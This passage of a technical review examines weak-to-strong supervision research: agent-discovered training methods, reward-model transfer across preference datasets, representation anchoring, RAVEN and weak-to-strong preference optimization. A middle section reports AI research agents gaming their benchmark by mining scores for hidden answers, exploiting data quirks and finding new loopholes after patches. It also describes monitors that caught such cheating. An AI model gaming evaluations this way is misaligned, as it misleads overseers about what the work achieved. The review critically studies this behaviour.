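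The posterior method weighs the two models' answers separately for each pair, whereas the 2023 confidence loss gave the student's answer the same weight on every example in a training batch.

It also makes the strong model's initial probabilities very important. If the strong model gives A only 52% in the example, the posterior for A is 24%, and the corrected label is close to the weak label. If it gives every pair about 50%, the two equations above become the same, and the error rates cannot be worked out.

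### What the other methods relied on

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. The one that reached 0.97 is not among them.

| Method | What it does with the weak labels | PGR on chat preference |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search with evolution strategy | Favours pairs where the label agrees with a signal inside the strong model, then tunes the student for consistent answers | 0.93 |
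| Posterior labels | Corrects each label using the strong model's own reading | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the labels that best fit the strong model's internal representation | 0.75 |
| Confidence curriculum | Trains on the supervisor's most confident half first, then on everything | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Softens the labels that the student finds hardest to learn | 0.62 |

The method that scored 0.93 uses the weak labels least directly. It starts with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which finds a direction in a model's internal activations without labels. The strong model reads each pair of replies in both orders, and CCS looks for a direction that picks out the same reply each time. CCS doesn't determine which end of the direction means "better", so the method chooses the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. It then oversamples the training pairs on which this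 signal and the weak supervisor agree.

After a short round of training, the method adjusts the student by trial and error. It makes small random changes to some of the student's weights and moves towards those that raise this score on unlabelled pairs:

$$s = \big(1 - |p - (1 - p')|\big)\cdot|2p - 1|$$

Here $p$ is the student's probability that the first reply is better, and $p'$ is its probability that the reply in first position is better after the two are swapped. A student that gives 0.9 before the swap and 0.2 after it scores 0.72, while one that gives 0.9 both times scores 0.16. The score rewards confidence and consistency without checking whether the student is right. A student that always preferred the longer reply with complete confidence would get a perfect score of 1. Only the weak labels and the CCS signal in the earlier steps push the student towards quality rather than length.

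*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) raises a related concern about CCS. Methods of this kind assume that the two answers occur about equally often in the training data. Comparisons between two replies meet this condition because the method can show every pair in both orders. Other tasks may not meet it, such as the paper's test case of spotting malicious scripts, which in ordinary use would be a small minority of all scripts.

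Overlap density is the method Wen and colleagues call alien, meaning people would have been unlikely to think of it. It checks whether pairs that the strong model treats as similar have the same weak label, and drops labels that differ from those of similar pairs. This should remove scattered errors, but it keeps systematic ones, because similar pairs share the mistake.

The confidence curriculum is so simple that its score of 0.68 raises a question about the baseline. Its first phase trains on the labels the supervisor was most confident in, which closely resembles one of the methods the humans had tuned, and none of those scored above 0.23. Its second phase trains more gently on all the data. That phase may account for the whole difference, but part of it could also come from the agents having had many more attempts at the test.

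### Transfer to math, code and a production model

To see whether the agents' ideas depended on the chat data, Wen and colleagues applied two of them to math and code. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate, but not add or remove any part of a method. The method that had scored 0.97 reached 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. Another high-scoring method scored 0.75 on math but made results worse on code.

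Wen and colleagues attribute the method's failure on code to its reliance on the strong model's zero-shot predictions (the answers it gives before any training), which are much weaker on code than on math. The method amplifies what the strong model can already tell, so it has little to amplify on code.

The trial at Anthropic had the same problem. The team applied the posterior-label method to Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system and a dataset of preferences about how helpful chat replies are. The best configuration improved the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between A and B on the production comparisons were too weak to correct many labels.

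The researchers suspect that the result comes from how they asked the model, not from a basic limit of the approach. They only had it answer with a single letter. It might have shown clearer preferences if it had reasoned before answering, or if they had used the probabilities it assigned to longer stretches of text, but they tested neither. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on, and work elsewhere only if those features are present.

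Accounts of this trial differ on which method it tested. Anthropic's summary says the team tried the agents' "most effective method". The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reports that the winning method showed no significant gain in production. But according to the technical write-up, the team tested the posterior-label method, which scored 0.78. The study reports no production trial of the 0.97 method, so it doesn't show whether that method would help in production. The trial does show that a method can score more than three times the human baseline on small public models and still add no measurable improvement to a production model.

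### Why 0.97 is not a clean test score

A test set gives an unbiased estimate of a method's quality only if nobody uses it to choose the method. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and saw a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between versions of a method.

With many submissions, lucky scores can inflate the result a good deal, even if no agent cheats. Suppose a supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 70%, and a method averages 65%, so its true PGR is 0.5. Its accuracy varies with the random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training), with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 100 runs with different seeds will score about 67.5%, which looks like a PGR of 0.75.

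Some agents went further and found ways to raise the score without improving the student's judgement. They fell into four broad kinds:

- repeatedly keeping the luckiest training run and building the next model on it,
- using the returned scores to work out some of the hidden test answers,
- relying on quirks of the data that happened to go with correct answers, such as which model had written a program,
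- and, on the code task, running the programs to see whether they worked, which made both the supervisor and the student irrelevant.

The researchers had predicted none of this, and the agents found new loopholes after the team patched the old ones. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was severe, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same behaviour came back. Anthropic says it disqualified the entries in which it detected cheating. This doesn't address any cheating it missed, or the ordinary bias from picking the best of many scores.

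The out-of-distribution benchmarks did not provide an independent check either, because they were part of the score that the agents were raising, and by the end the agents had tuned their methods to them as well. On math and code, shortcuts that worked on the training data also worked on the out-of-distribution problems, so a good score there did not rule out a shortcut. Wen and colleagues conclude that a discovered method needs testing on entirely new datasets. Their math and code results come closest to such a test, although tuning the settings for each task may have brought back some of the same bias.

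*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a follow-up from an overlapping team, used stricter scoring and a different problem. Newer agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. They submitted a trained model instead of predictions and never saw the test questions, so they could not adjust individual answers. Another benchmark stayed hidden from them throughout. A monitor, itself a copy of Claude, read each method's code before the agent could run it, and another monitor reviewed the agents' records afterwards.

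Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three of its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. For all ten behaviours, the leading method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, a kind of check that the 0.97 result lacks. Even so, the researchers warn that the agents' best score is biased upwards because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. They also found that gains from tuning a method to a single benchmark did not carry over to others. In the April study, the agents had tuned their methods to a single task.

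### What the agents did and what the students recovered

Wen and colleagues conclude that agents can already do useful research on outcome-gradable problems. This conclusion holds even if luck considerably inflated the PGR of 0.97, because the agents produced several working methods that the researchers had not thought of, some of them in directions the researchers had expected to fail. Reading and checking the methods also took the researchers far less time than inventing them would have. The follow-up supports the conclusion on a different problem with stricter scoring, where the agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven behaviours for which people had proposed ideas. Each of the 28 had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison either.

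Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, writes that proposing research directions was "the only meaningful role a human played" in the April study. This seems to leave out most of what the humans did. They chose the problem and the models, built three datasets, chose PGR as the measure, and identified the entries in which agents had cheated. Proposing directions may be the part that agents could most easily take over. In the follow-up, 30 runs that started from a specific human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own. Assigned directions did help the April agents, but the directions were vague and helped mainly by keeping the agents from all working on the same thing.

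In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) groups benchmark design with conceptual research, which relies on judgement about what to aim for, rather than with running experiments. He notes that designing the benchmark is often the hardest part of empirical work. By this division, the April agents automated the experiments and left the benchmark design to people. Anthropic similarly calls the problem unusually well suited to automation and says the results do not make its models general-purpose alignment scientists.

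The size of the PGR matters more for what the study shows about weak supervision itself. The results give good reason to think that people can recover much more of the performance gap on public preference data than naive fine-tuning does. Five different methods scored between 0.62 and 0.93, and the method that scored 0.97 kept most of its advantage on math. Lucky runs could account for some of the 0.74 rise over the human baseline, but probably not all of it.

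It is harder to say how much of that recovery came from the weak supervisor. Most of the methods in the table rely on the strong model's own readings or internal representations and use the weak labels to orient them. That fits the idea of elicitation, and it would explain why results were worse on code and on the production data, where the strong model's first answers were less informative. The study did not rerun the best method with random labels in place of the supervisor's. If the student still did well in that test, the supervisor would have contributed little beyond a way of telling better from worse.

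## Whether weakly supervised reward models hold up on other preference data

Burns and colleagues tested their reward models on comparisons from the same mixture of data the models had trained on. A reward model that does well on this test can predict the choices of one group of labellers, but an assistant will get requests unlike any those labellers saw. Anthropic's automated-research experiment also scored its agents on two benchmarks from other sources, but the agents tuned their methods to those too.

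### What a held-out split cannot show

A held-out split is a set of comparisons that researchers remove from a dataset before training and use for testing afterwards. It has the same kinds of prompts and replies as the training data, judged by the same labellers under the same instructions. Any habit in the labelling therefore appears in both parts, so a model that has learned the habit instead of what people want will score just as well.

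A preference for longer replies, for example, can help a reward model on one dataset and hurt it on another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer replies are over-represented among the preferred ones in preference datasets. In Anthropic Helpful, a public dataset of comparisons, the preferred reply is the longer one in 59% of pairs, so a model that always picked the longer reply would be right about 59% of the time on both the training and held-out pairs. The same rule would usually be wrong on RAIL, a dataset about responsible behaviour, where the preferred reply is longer in only 34% of pairs. Formatting may work similarly. The models examined in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) favoured structured replies 89.5% of the time.

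A reward model's preference for longer replies isn't always a mistake, since people sometimes want more detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two attempts to weaken the link between length and reward. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer reply. Testing on another dataset exposes learned preferences that the two datasets don't share, but it doesn't settle which preferences are genuine.

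### Six datasets and three measures

Le, Cao and colleagues ran such tests for *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using three public datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness.

| Dataset | Category | Basis of the labels | Preferred reply is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | Helpfulness | People choose between two replies | 59% |
| HelpSteer3 | Helpfulness | Several people grade how much better one reply is | 56% |
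| UltraFeedback | Helpfulness | GPT-4 rates several qualities | 56% |
| Anthropic Harmless | Harmlessness | People choose between two replies | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | The safer reply wins | 38% |
| RAIL | Harmlessness | Ratings on several responsible-AI criteria | 34% |

Datasets in the same category can still differ a lot. Preferred replies average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Label quality may differ too. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which introduced HelpSteer3, criticises the older Anthropic data for relying on crowd workers with limited quality control and on replies from fairly weak models.

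Each experiment applied the usual weak-to-strong procedure to one source dataset. The team then tested the supervisor and the student on that dataset's held-out split and on the two other datasets in the same category, which neither model had seen. One set of experiments used Llama models, with 1 billion parameters for the supervisor and 8 billion for the student, and the other used Qwen models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion. This gives 12 students for each training method and 24 tests on unseen data. All scores are averages over three random seeds.

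Let $A_w(S,T)$ be the accuracy on dataset $T$ of a supervisor trained on dataset $S$, and $A_m(S,T)$ the accuracy of its student. The study uses three measures besides PGR:

$$\text{raw gain} = A_m(S,S) - A_w(S,S)$$

$$\text{out-of-distribution gain} = A_m(S,T) - A_w(S,T)$$

$$\text{net transfer score} = \text{out-of-distribution gain} - \max(0,\,-\text{raw gain})$$

The raw gain is the student's improvement over its supervisor on the source dataset, and the out-of-distribution gain is its improvement on an unseen dataset. The net transfer score is the out-of-distribution gain minus any loss on the source. For example, one Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 beat its supervisor by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but fell 15.67 points behind it on HelpSteer3, so its net transfer score is $9.95 - 15.67 = -5.72$.

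All three measures are relative to the supervisor, so a student can show a large gain and still be a poor reward model. The Llama supervisor trained on HelpSteer3 was right on only 53% of Anthropic Helpful's comparisons, less than always picking the longer reply would score. A student trained with the confidence loss beat it by 8 points but reached only 61%. The same 8-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% when trained on Anthropic Helpful's own labels.

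### What carried over

The table shows four students' gains over their supervisors, in percentage points. In SEAM, an earlier method, the strong model writes reasons for and against each reply before any training, and the weak model then chooses the label.

| Student and source dataset | Method | Gain on the source | Gains on unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, UltraFeedback | Naive fine-tuning | 1.74 | HelpSteer3 5.79, Anthropic Helpful 0.60 |
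| Llama, HelpSteer3 | SEAM | −15.67 | Anthropic Helpful 9.95, UltraFeedback 6.25 |
| Qwen, PKU-SafeRLHF | Confidence loss | 1.23 | Anthropic Harmless −0.39, RAIL 1.54 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | Confidence loss | −2.30 | Anthropic Helpful −1.58, UltraFeedback 4.40 |

The Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF has a PGR of 1537.5% on its source data. The PGR is this high because the student (89.20%) beat its supervisor (87.97%) by 1.23 points, while the ceiling (88.05%) was only 0.08 points above the supervisor. On Anthropic Harmless, the same student scored 0.39 points below its supervisor. That loss is smaller than the variation between random seeds, so it is better described as no transfer than as harm. A developer could not have predicted this lack of transfer from the PGR on the source data.

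Le and colleagues conclude that gains on the source data can hide fragile transfer. Their accuracy figures also support a more hopeful reading, that the student's advantage over its supervisor usually carried over to unseen data and was often larger there. Students trained with naive fine-tuning beat their supervisors in 22 of the 24 tests on unseen data, tied in one and lost by 0.04 points in the other. Their average gain was about 2.4 points on unseen data, compared with 1.2 on the source data.

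What did not carry over was accuracy. On average, the naive students were 1.0 point below a model trained on correct labels when tested on the source dataset. On an unseen dataset, they were 6.4 points below a model trained on that dataset's own correct labels. The team split this second gap into two parts:

$$\underbrace{A_{\text{gold}}(T,T) - A_{\text{gold}}(S,T)}_{\text{cost of training on another dataset}} + \underbrace{A_{\text{gold}}(S,T) - A_m(S,T)}_{\text{cost of weak labels}}$$

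Here $A_{\text{gold}}(S,T)$ is the accuracy on $T$ of the strong model trained on correct labels from $S$. With naive fine-tuning, the Llama student scored 72.6% on Anthropic Helpful when trained on correct labels from that dataset, 61.0% when trained on correct labels from HelpSteer3, and 54.4% when trained on weak labels from HelpSteer3. Changing datasets lowered accuracy by 11.7 points, and weak labels lowered it by another 6.6. Averaged over all 24 tests, these drops were 5.2 and 1.2 points, so most of the shortfall would remain if the supervisor had made no mistakes.

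*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), which used only correct labels, is consistent with this. It trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback. Accuracy depended partly on how well the training pairs covered the kinds of comparison in the test.

Training on a different dataset can improve a reward model's accuracy. The Llama model trained on correct PKU-SafeRLHF labels scored 89.3% on that dataset's test split, while the one trained on correct RAIL labels scored 96.5% on the same split. The 89.3% "ceiling" is therefore low, and a weakly supervised student can exceed it without having learned anything remarkable.

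Good transfer doesn't prove that a reward model has learned what people want, either. Longer replies win more often in all three helpfulness datasets and less often in all three harmlessness datasets. The team tested each student only within its own category, so a student that relied on length would keep its advantage. *Generalization Analogies* (2023), an earlier set of tests with 69 changes of distribution, found a similar problem. Its reward models transferred remarkably well across very different kinds of data, partly because they tended to favour low-perplexity replies, meaning text that a language model can easily predict.

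### Keeping the student close to its pretrained self

Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on weak labels from one dataset shifts the student's internal representations towards features of that dataset. The pretrained model may already have a broadly useful representation of what makes a reply good, and fine-tuning could overwrite some of it with patterns that help only on that dataset.

Their remedy, representation anchoring, adds a penalty for moving too far. They keep a frozen copy of the pretrained strong model and run every reply through both the copy and the student. For a prompt $x$ and reply $y$, the distance between the two is

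$$D(x,y) = \frac{1}{d\,n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big\lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{ref}} \big\rVert^2$$

where $h_t$ is the student's hidden state (its list of $d$ internal numbers) at token $t$ of the reply, $h_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy's, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the reply. $D$ is the average squared change per number, so if every number shifts by 0.5, $D$ is 0.25 whatever the reply's length. The full loss for a pair of replies $y_a$ and $y_b$ is

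$$L = L_{\text{weak}} + \lambda\,\big[D(x,y_a) + D(x,y_b)\big]$$

$L_{\text{weak}}$ is the usual cross-entropy against the supervisor's probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The main version uses the last layer's hidden states, which feed directly into the reward score. Training took about 14% longer in a typical run, and the team discarded the copy afterwards.

The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 improved most. Its gain over the supervisor rose from 1.5 points with naive fine-tuning to 8.2 with anchoring on Anthropic Helpful, and from 4.8 to 7.9 on UltraFeedback. Across all experiments, anchoring raised the average gain from about 2.4 to 3.4 points on unseen data and from about 1.2 to 2.3 on source data, so it seems to improve training on weak labels in general rather than transfer specifically. On unseen data, the average shortfall caused by weak labels fell from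 1.2 points to 0.2, which leaves little for similar methods to recover.

Anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with naive fine-tuning, the confidence loss and SEAM, but this count somewhat overstates its advantage. The comparisons cover 12 raw gains, 24 out-of-distribution gains and 24 net transfer scores. A student's out-of-distribution gain equals its net transfer score if it loses nothing on its source data. Anchored students never lost anything there, so each of their transfer results counts twice. On a stricter measure, distance from a model trained on the target dataset's correct labels, anchored students came closest in about 11 of 24 tests.

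The clearest failure is the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3. With anchoring, it beat its supervisor by 0.33 points on HelpSteer3 and 4.69 on UltraFeedback but fell 2.61 points short on Anthropic Helpful (56.8% against 59.4%). Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it applied to did not fix this. Better labels would not have fixed it either, because the same model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels scored 58.4%, still below the supervisor. The preferences in HelpSteer3 may be a poor guide to those in Anthropic Helpful, and a large model that learns them more thoroughly can end up less accurate there.

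Two experiments offer evidence on whether drift is the cause. Anchored students stayed closer to the pretrained model than naive students, mostly in the middle and final layers. The team also froze the Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 and trained a linear probe on each one's representations, using correct HelpSteer3 labels. The probe scored 60.0% on Anthropic Helpful for the anchored student and 55.1% for the naive student, so anchoring had preserved more information about people's preferences.

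Less drift was not always better. Le and colleagues tried penalties of $10^{-2}$, $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-4}$, and the weakest was best or tied in all nine comparisons, although the strongest kept the student closest to its starting point. They did not try anything weaker, so the best value could be lower. Other ways of restraining training also helped in the main Llama experiment. Stopping early beat naive fine-tuning on all three datasets, and on UltraFeedback a penalty on changes to the model's weights beat anchoring, gaining 9.03 points against 7.93. The researchers say their datasets differ in too many ways to establish drift as the only cause.

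The team also ran a small test of the reward models in the way a developer would use them, having each model pick the best of four replies to prompts from UltraFeedback. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 picked the best reply 45.2% of the time with naive fine-tuning and 48.9% with anchoring, where guessing would give 25%. The naive student trained on UltraFeedback itself reached 53.6%. Like Burns and colleagues, the team did not train an assistant on the scores.

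### When the supervisor labels unfamiliar data

In those experiments, the supervisors only labelled data like their own training data. People overseeing a very capable system might also have to judge kinds of work they were never trained to judge. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) studied this harder case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. They trained weak supervisors on one dataset and had them label another for the students. The test data came from the second dataset.

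The first test used ImageNet photographs with 19 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur, fog and noise. AlexNet, trained on clean photographs, labelled the corrupted ones for a stronger vision model, the student. The student did worse than AlexNet on 11 of the 19 corruptions, mostly by less than one percentage point. With glass blur, for example, AlexNet was right on 9.6% of images in one version of the experiment and the student on 7.8%, against a ceiling of 31.8%. The student can only pick out the task if the labels still carry information about it, and AlexNet's labels were often close to useless. On brightened images, where AlexNet was still right 40.6% of the time, the student recovered about 17% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the student's ceiling.

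Their remedy, called RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and learns how much to trust each one. In the unfamiliar setting, supervisors that differed only in their random seed varied much more in accuracy than they did on familiar data, so choosing between them matters more. The student trains on a weighted mixture of their predictions:

$$L = \text{CE}\Big(f_s(x),\; \sum_{i=1}^{M} \theta_i\, f_{w_i}(x)\Big), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M}\theta_i = 1$$

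Here $f_s$ is the student, $f_{w_i}$ is supervisor $i$, and $\theta_i$ is that supervisor's weight. Training alternates between updating the student and updating the weights. The student's loss could fall simply because the weights shift toward whichever supervisor already agrees with it, so RAVEN starts with equal weights and trains only on examples where all the supervisors agree. By the end of training, the most accurate supervisor usually had the highest weight, although RAVEN had no correct labels to identify that supervisor.

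Weakly supervised reward models can't be guaranteed to hold up on other preference data. *Accuracy Is Not Value* constructs two situations in which the inputs, the supervisors' answers and the trained students are identical, but the correct answers differ. The best weights for the two supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 in one situation and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other, so no method can choose correctly in both without some correct labels. The proof covers a simplified linear student, but the point is general. Jeon and colleagues explain RAVEN's success by assuming that the supervisors' combined prediction is usually close to the best supervisor's. If most of the supervisors share a mistake, RAVEN could give more weight to those that make it.

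In another test, on preference data, three small reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and then labelled its harmlessness comparisons. These labels could easily be bad, since a supervisor that had learned to favour longer replies would mislabel more than half of the harmlessness pairs. The student was a 7-billion-parameter text generator, not a reward model, and it trained directly on the labelled pairs. GPT-4o then compared the student's replies from before and after this training, and the win rate is the share of comparisons won by the later replies.

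| Training setup | Supervisor | Naive student | Equal weights | RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness supervisors label harmlessness data | 59.8% | 61.4% (PGR 22%) | 62.7% (41%) | 64.0% (59%) | 67.0% |
| Harmlessness supervisors label harmlessness data | 59.8% | 61.5% (PGR 23%) | 61.4% (22%) | 63.6% (53%) | 67.0% |

RAVEN did best in both setups, but the change of data barely affected the naive student. This may be because the helpfulness setup had three times as many training examples, which would offset some of the damage from worse labels. The published supervisor scores are identical in the two setups, so they don't show how poorly the helpfulness supervisors performed. The win rates measure improvement as judged by GPT-4o, so a PGR computed from them isn't comparable with one computed from how often a reward model matches people's choices.

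Another approach is to predict which of a supervisor's labels are wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to do this from the supervisor's internal activations, using a dataset with known answers. They then used it to filter the supervisor's labels on other datasets. On multiple-choice questions, a 13-billion-parameter student with a 1-billion-parameter supervisor scored 74.7% after training on a random selection of the supervisor's labels, 80.9% after training on the filtered labels and 81.2% after training on correct ones. The filter worked on new question sets in the same format but got worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. They did not test it on preferences, where transfer would be harder because labellers on different datasets can disagree about which reply is better, and a filter trained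 on one dataset would learn what counts as a mistake in that dataset.

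## Training a text-generating model from a smaller aligned model

Reward models only judge replies, while an assistant has to write its own. Jeon and colleagues trained a text generator, but it learned from pairs of replies that smaller models had labelled.

Three other methods use no such labels. Each starts with a small model that has had alignment training, which moves a model towards the responses its developers want. The method compares this small model with a copy saved before that training and uses the difference to teach a larger model.

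### The implicit reward

A language model gives a probability to each token in a text, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. The product is tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm. The implicit reward for a response is its log-probability under the small model after alignment training minus its log-probability before, which equals the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. If training raises the log-probability of response A from −56 to −50 and that of response B from −43 to −42, A's reward is +6 and B's is +1.

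The trained model is still about 3,000 times more likely to produce B than A, perhaps only because B is shorter or more conventionally worded. But training made A about 400 times more likely and B less than three times more likely, so A seems to have more of whatever the training encouraged.

The case for calling this score a reward comes from a common form of reinforcement learning. It maximizes a reward $r$ minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. The best possible model for that objective has an exact formula, and taking logs gives

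$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when two such responses are compared. If the formula holds in the example, A's reward is $5\beta$ higher than B's. Scores for responses to different prompts can't be compared this way.

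Subtracting the earlier log-probability removes the preferences the small model had before alignment training but keeps any mistakes the training introduced. If the training taught the small model to write longer replies regardless of quality, longer replies will tend to score higher.

### Weak-to-strong preference optimization

Earlier methods added this difference to a larger model's predictions while it was generating text. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, used it to train the larger model instead. The small model writes nothing and labels nothing. Its two saved copies each supply a log-probability for replies that already exist in a dataset, and the student learns to change its own log-probabilities in proportion:

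$$L = \frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma\,\log\frac{\pi^{\text{strong}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{strong}}_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi^{\text{weak}}_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{weak}}_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the reply and $\gamma$ sets how far the student moves. Response A has a weak shift of +6. If the student's log-probability for A starts at −45 and $\gamma$ is 1, the loss is zero when it reaches −39. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, the log-probability would have to rise by 60, which is impossible because it cannot exceed zero. The main chat experiments used 0.1, which pushed the student much further than training had moved the small model. Zhu and colleagues describe the student as amplifying the small model's alignment, and some of that amplification comes from this setting.

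The first test used a fixed scoring rule that counted a summary of a news article as good if it was 20 to 30 tokens long. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on this rule with reinforcement learning, then used the difference between the model before and after this training to train the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model kept to the range about as well as the strong ceiling, a 7-billion-parameter model trained directly on the rule, but length is a very simple property to pass on.

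In the more ambitious chat experiments, the team trained small models on UltraFeedback, the preference dataset rated by GPT-4, using direct preference optimization (DPO). This method trains a text generator on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. Using only the preferred replies, the larger student then learned from how DPO had shifted the small model. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts on which a judge compares each reply with one from GPT-4.

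| Student | Small model, before and after DPO | Student before training | Student after its own DPO | Student after weak-to-strong training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, base version tuned on chats | 0.9%, 2.6% | 5.3% | 10.7% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2 7B, instruction-tuned | 2.4%, 4.0% | 39.7% | 39.3% | 49.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 12.6%, 11.2% | 48.3% | 48.2% | 57.2% |

In the Llama experiment, DPO made the small model slightly worse on this benchmark, but its shift still improved the student by about nine points. Zhu and colleagues say they cannot explain why the larger model gains so much more than the small one.

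The students all beat their teachers, but this means little because they were already far ahead before training. For example, with its own DPO score as the ceiling, the instruction-tuned Qwen2 model would have a PGR of $(49.6-4.0)/(39.3-4.0)$, or about 1.29. Its PGR would already have been 1.01 without any training from the small model. Comparing the student before and after training is more useful and shows a gain of 9.9 points.

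DPO on the same data is also a doubtful ceiling because it did not improve the two instruction-tuned students. For the base version of Qwen2 7B, the team applied its method to copies of the 7-billion-parameter model from before and after DPO. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, a second judge scored the student at 15.3% and DPO at 11.2%, so DPO had not used all the preference signal available to it. The same judge gave 27.7% to the student taught by the 1.5-billion-parameter pair, and the reason the smaller pair taught better is unknown.

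A win in the table means that the language model GPT-4o mini preferred the student's reply, which is weaker evidence than a correct answer would be. GPT-4 also rated the replies in the training data, so the student may partly be learning the preferences of one family of models and then being judged by a model from the same family. Zhu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B judge the same comparisons and got the same ranking, with the instruction-tuned Qwen2 student's win rate rising from 34.4% to 45.2%. Reply length does not explain the result either. On AlpacaEval 2, a similar benchmark that can correct for longer replies, the student's corrected win rate rose from 30.7% to 47.0%. The two model judges could still share a bias that this correction misses.

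The results were different on the five tests with answer keys. The same student improved by 6 points on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer wrongly, but its scores on the other four, which cover general knowledge and mathematics, changed by 0.1 points on average. The training changed how the model replies in conversation without making it more knowledgeable, which is roughly what Zhu and colleagues were aiming for.

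The quality of the replies in the dataset also matters. The student's win rate, as judged by Qwen2.5-72B, rose by 10.8 points when it trained on the replies UltraFeedback had marked as better, and by 5.9 points when it trained on the worse ones. So the small model's shift is useful even on poor text, but a substantial part of the gain comes from good text.

### Contrastive weak-to-strong generalization

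*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), first released in October 2025, uses the same ratio to make the small model write better training examples. The method, called ConG, does this through contrastive decoding, which picks each next token by comparing two models' predictions. A token's score is

$$g = (1-\alpha)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}}{\pi_{\text{before}}} + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{after}}$$

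Suppose the small model gave one token a probability of 0.5 both before and after alignment training, while another token's probability rose from 0.1 to 0.3. Ordinary decoding would pick the first. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the first scores −0.35 and the second −0.05, so the method picks the second. It considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the most likely token. Without this limit, it could pick a nonsensical token because its probability rose from one in a million to one in a thousand.

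The larger student model first learns to reproduce the small model's contrastive replies. It then writes its own reply to each prompt, and DPO trains it to prefer the contrastive reply. The paper supports this preference with a proof that the contrastive reply has the higher expected implicit reward. But the small model defines that reward, so the proof doesn't show that the reply is better. On any prompt where the student already writes the better answer, DPO trains it to prefer the worse one.

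The experiments paired 3-billion-parameter models with students of 7 or 8 billion parameters. All the models were instruction-tuned. The table shows the average of four win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

| Model | Qwen2.5, 3B to 7B | Llama 3, 3B to 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before DPO | 22.8 | 21.7 |
| Small model after DPO | 37.8 | 31.3 |
| Student before training | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Student trained on the aligned small model's ordinary replies | 35.9 | 27.2 |
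| Student trained with an altered version of Zhu and colleagues' method | 25.6 | 18.1 |
| Student after ConG's first stage | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| Student after both stages | 52.7 | 41.6 |

Once aligned, these small models outperformed the students, unlike those in Zhu and colleagues' chat tests. The students then overtook their teachers by 10 to 15 points, but training on ordinary replies was not enough for them to do so. The gains also appeared when the two models came from different families, though they shrank as the size gap grew.

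The altered baseline in the ConG comparison should not count against Zhu and colleagues' original method. They trained their students on replies from an existing dataset. The ConG researchers replaced these with replies sampled from the small model, saying that this would lower performance but better match the weak-to-strong setting. The student then performed well below its starting level. Zhu and colleagues had seen gains even with UltraFeedback's rejected replies, so their method may depend more on the text coming from outside the small model than on its quality.

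ConG's claim to work without explicit reward modeling is also a little overstated. To align the small models, the team sampled five replies per prompt from them and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to pick the best and worst. The preferences that the small models passed on to the strong student therefore came from a model about as large as the student.

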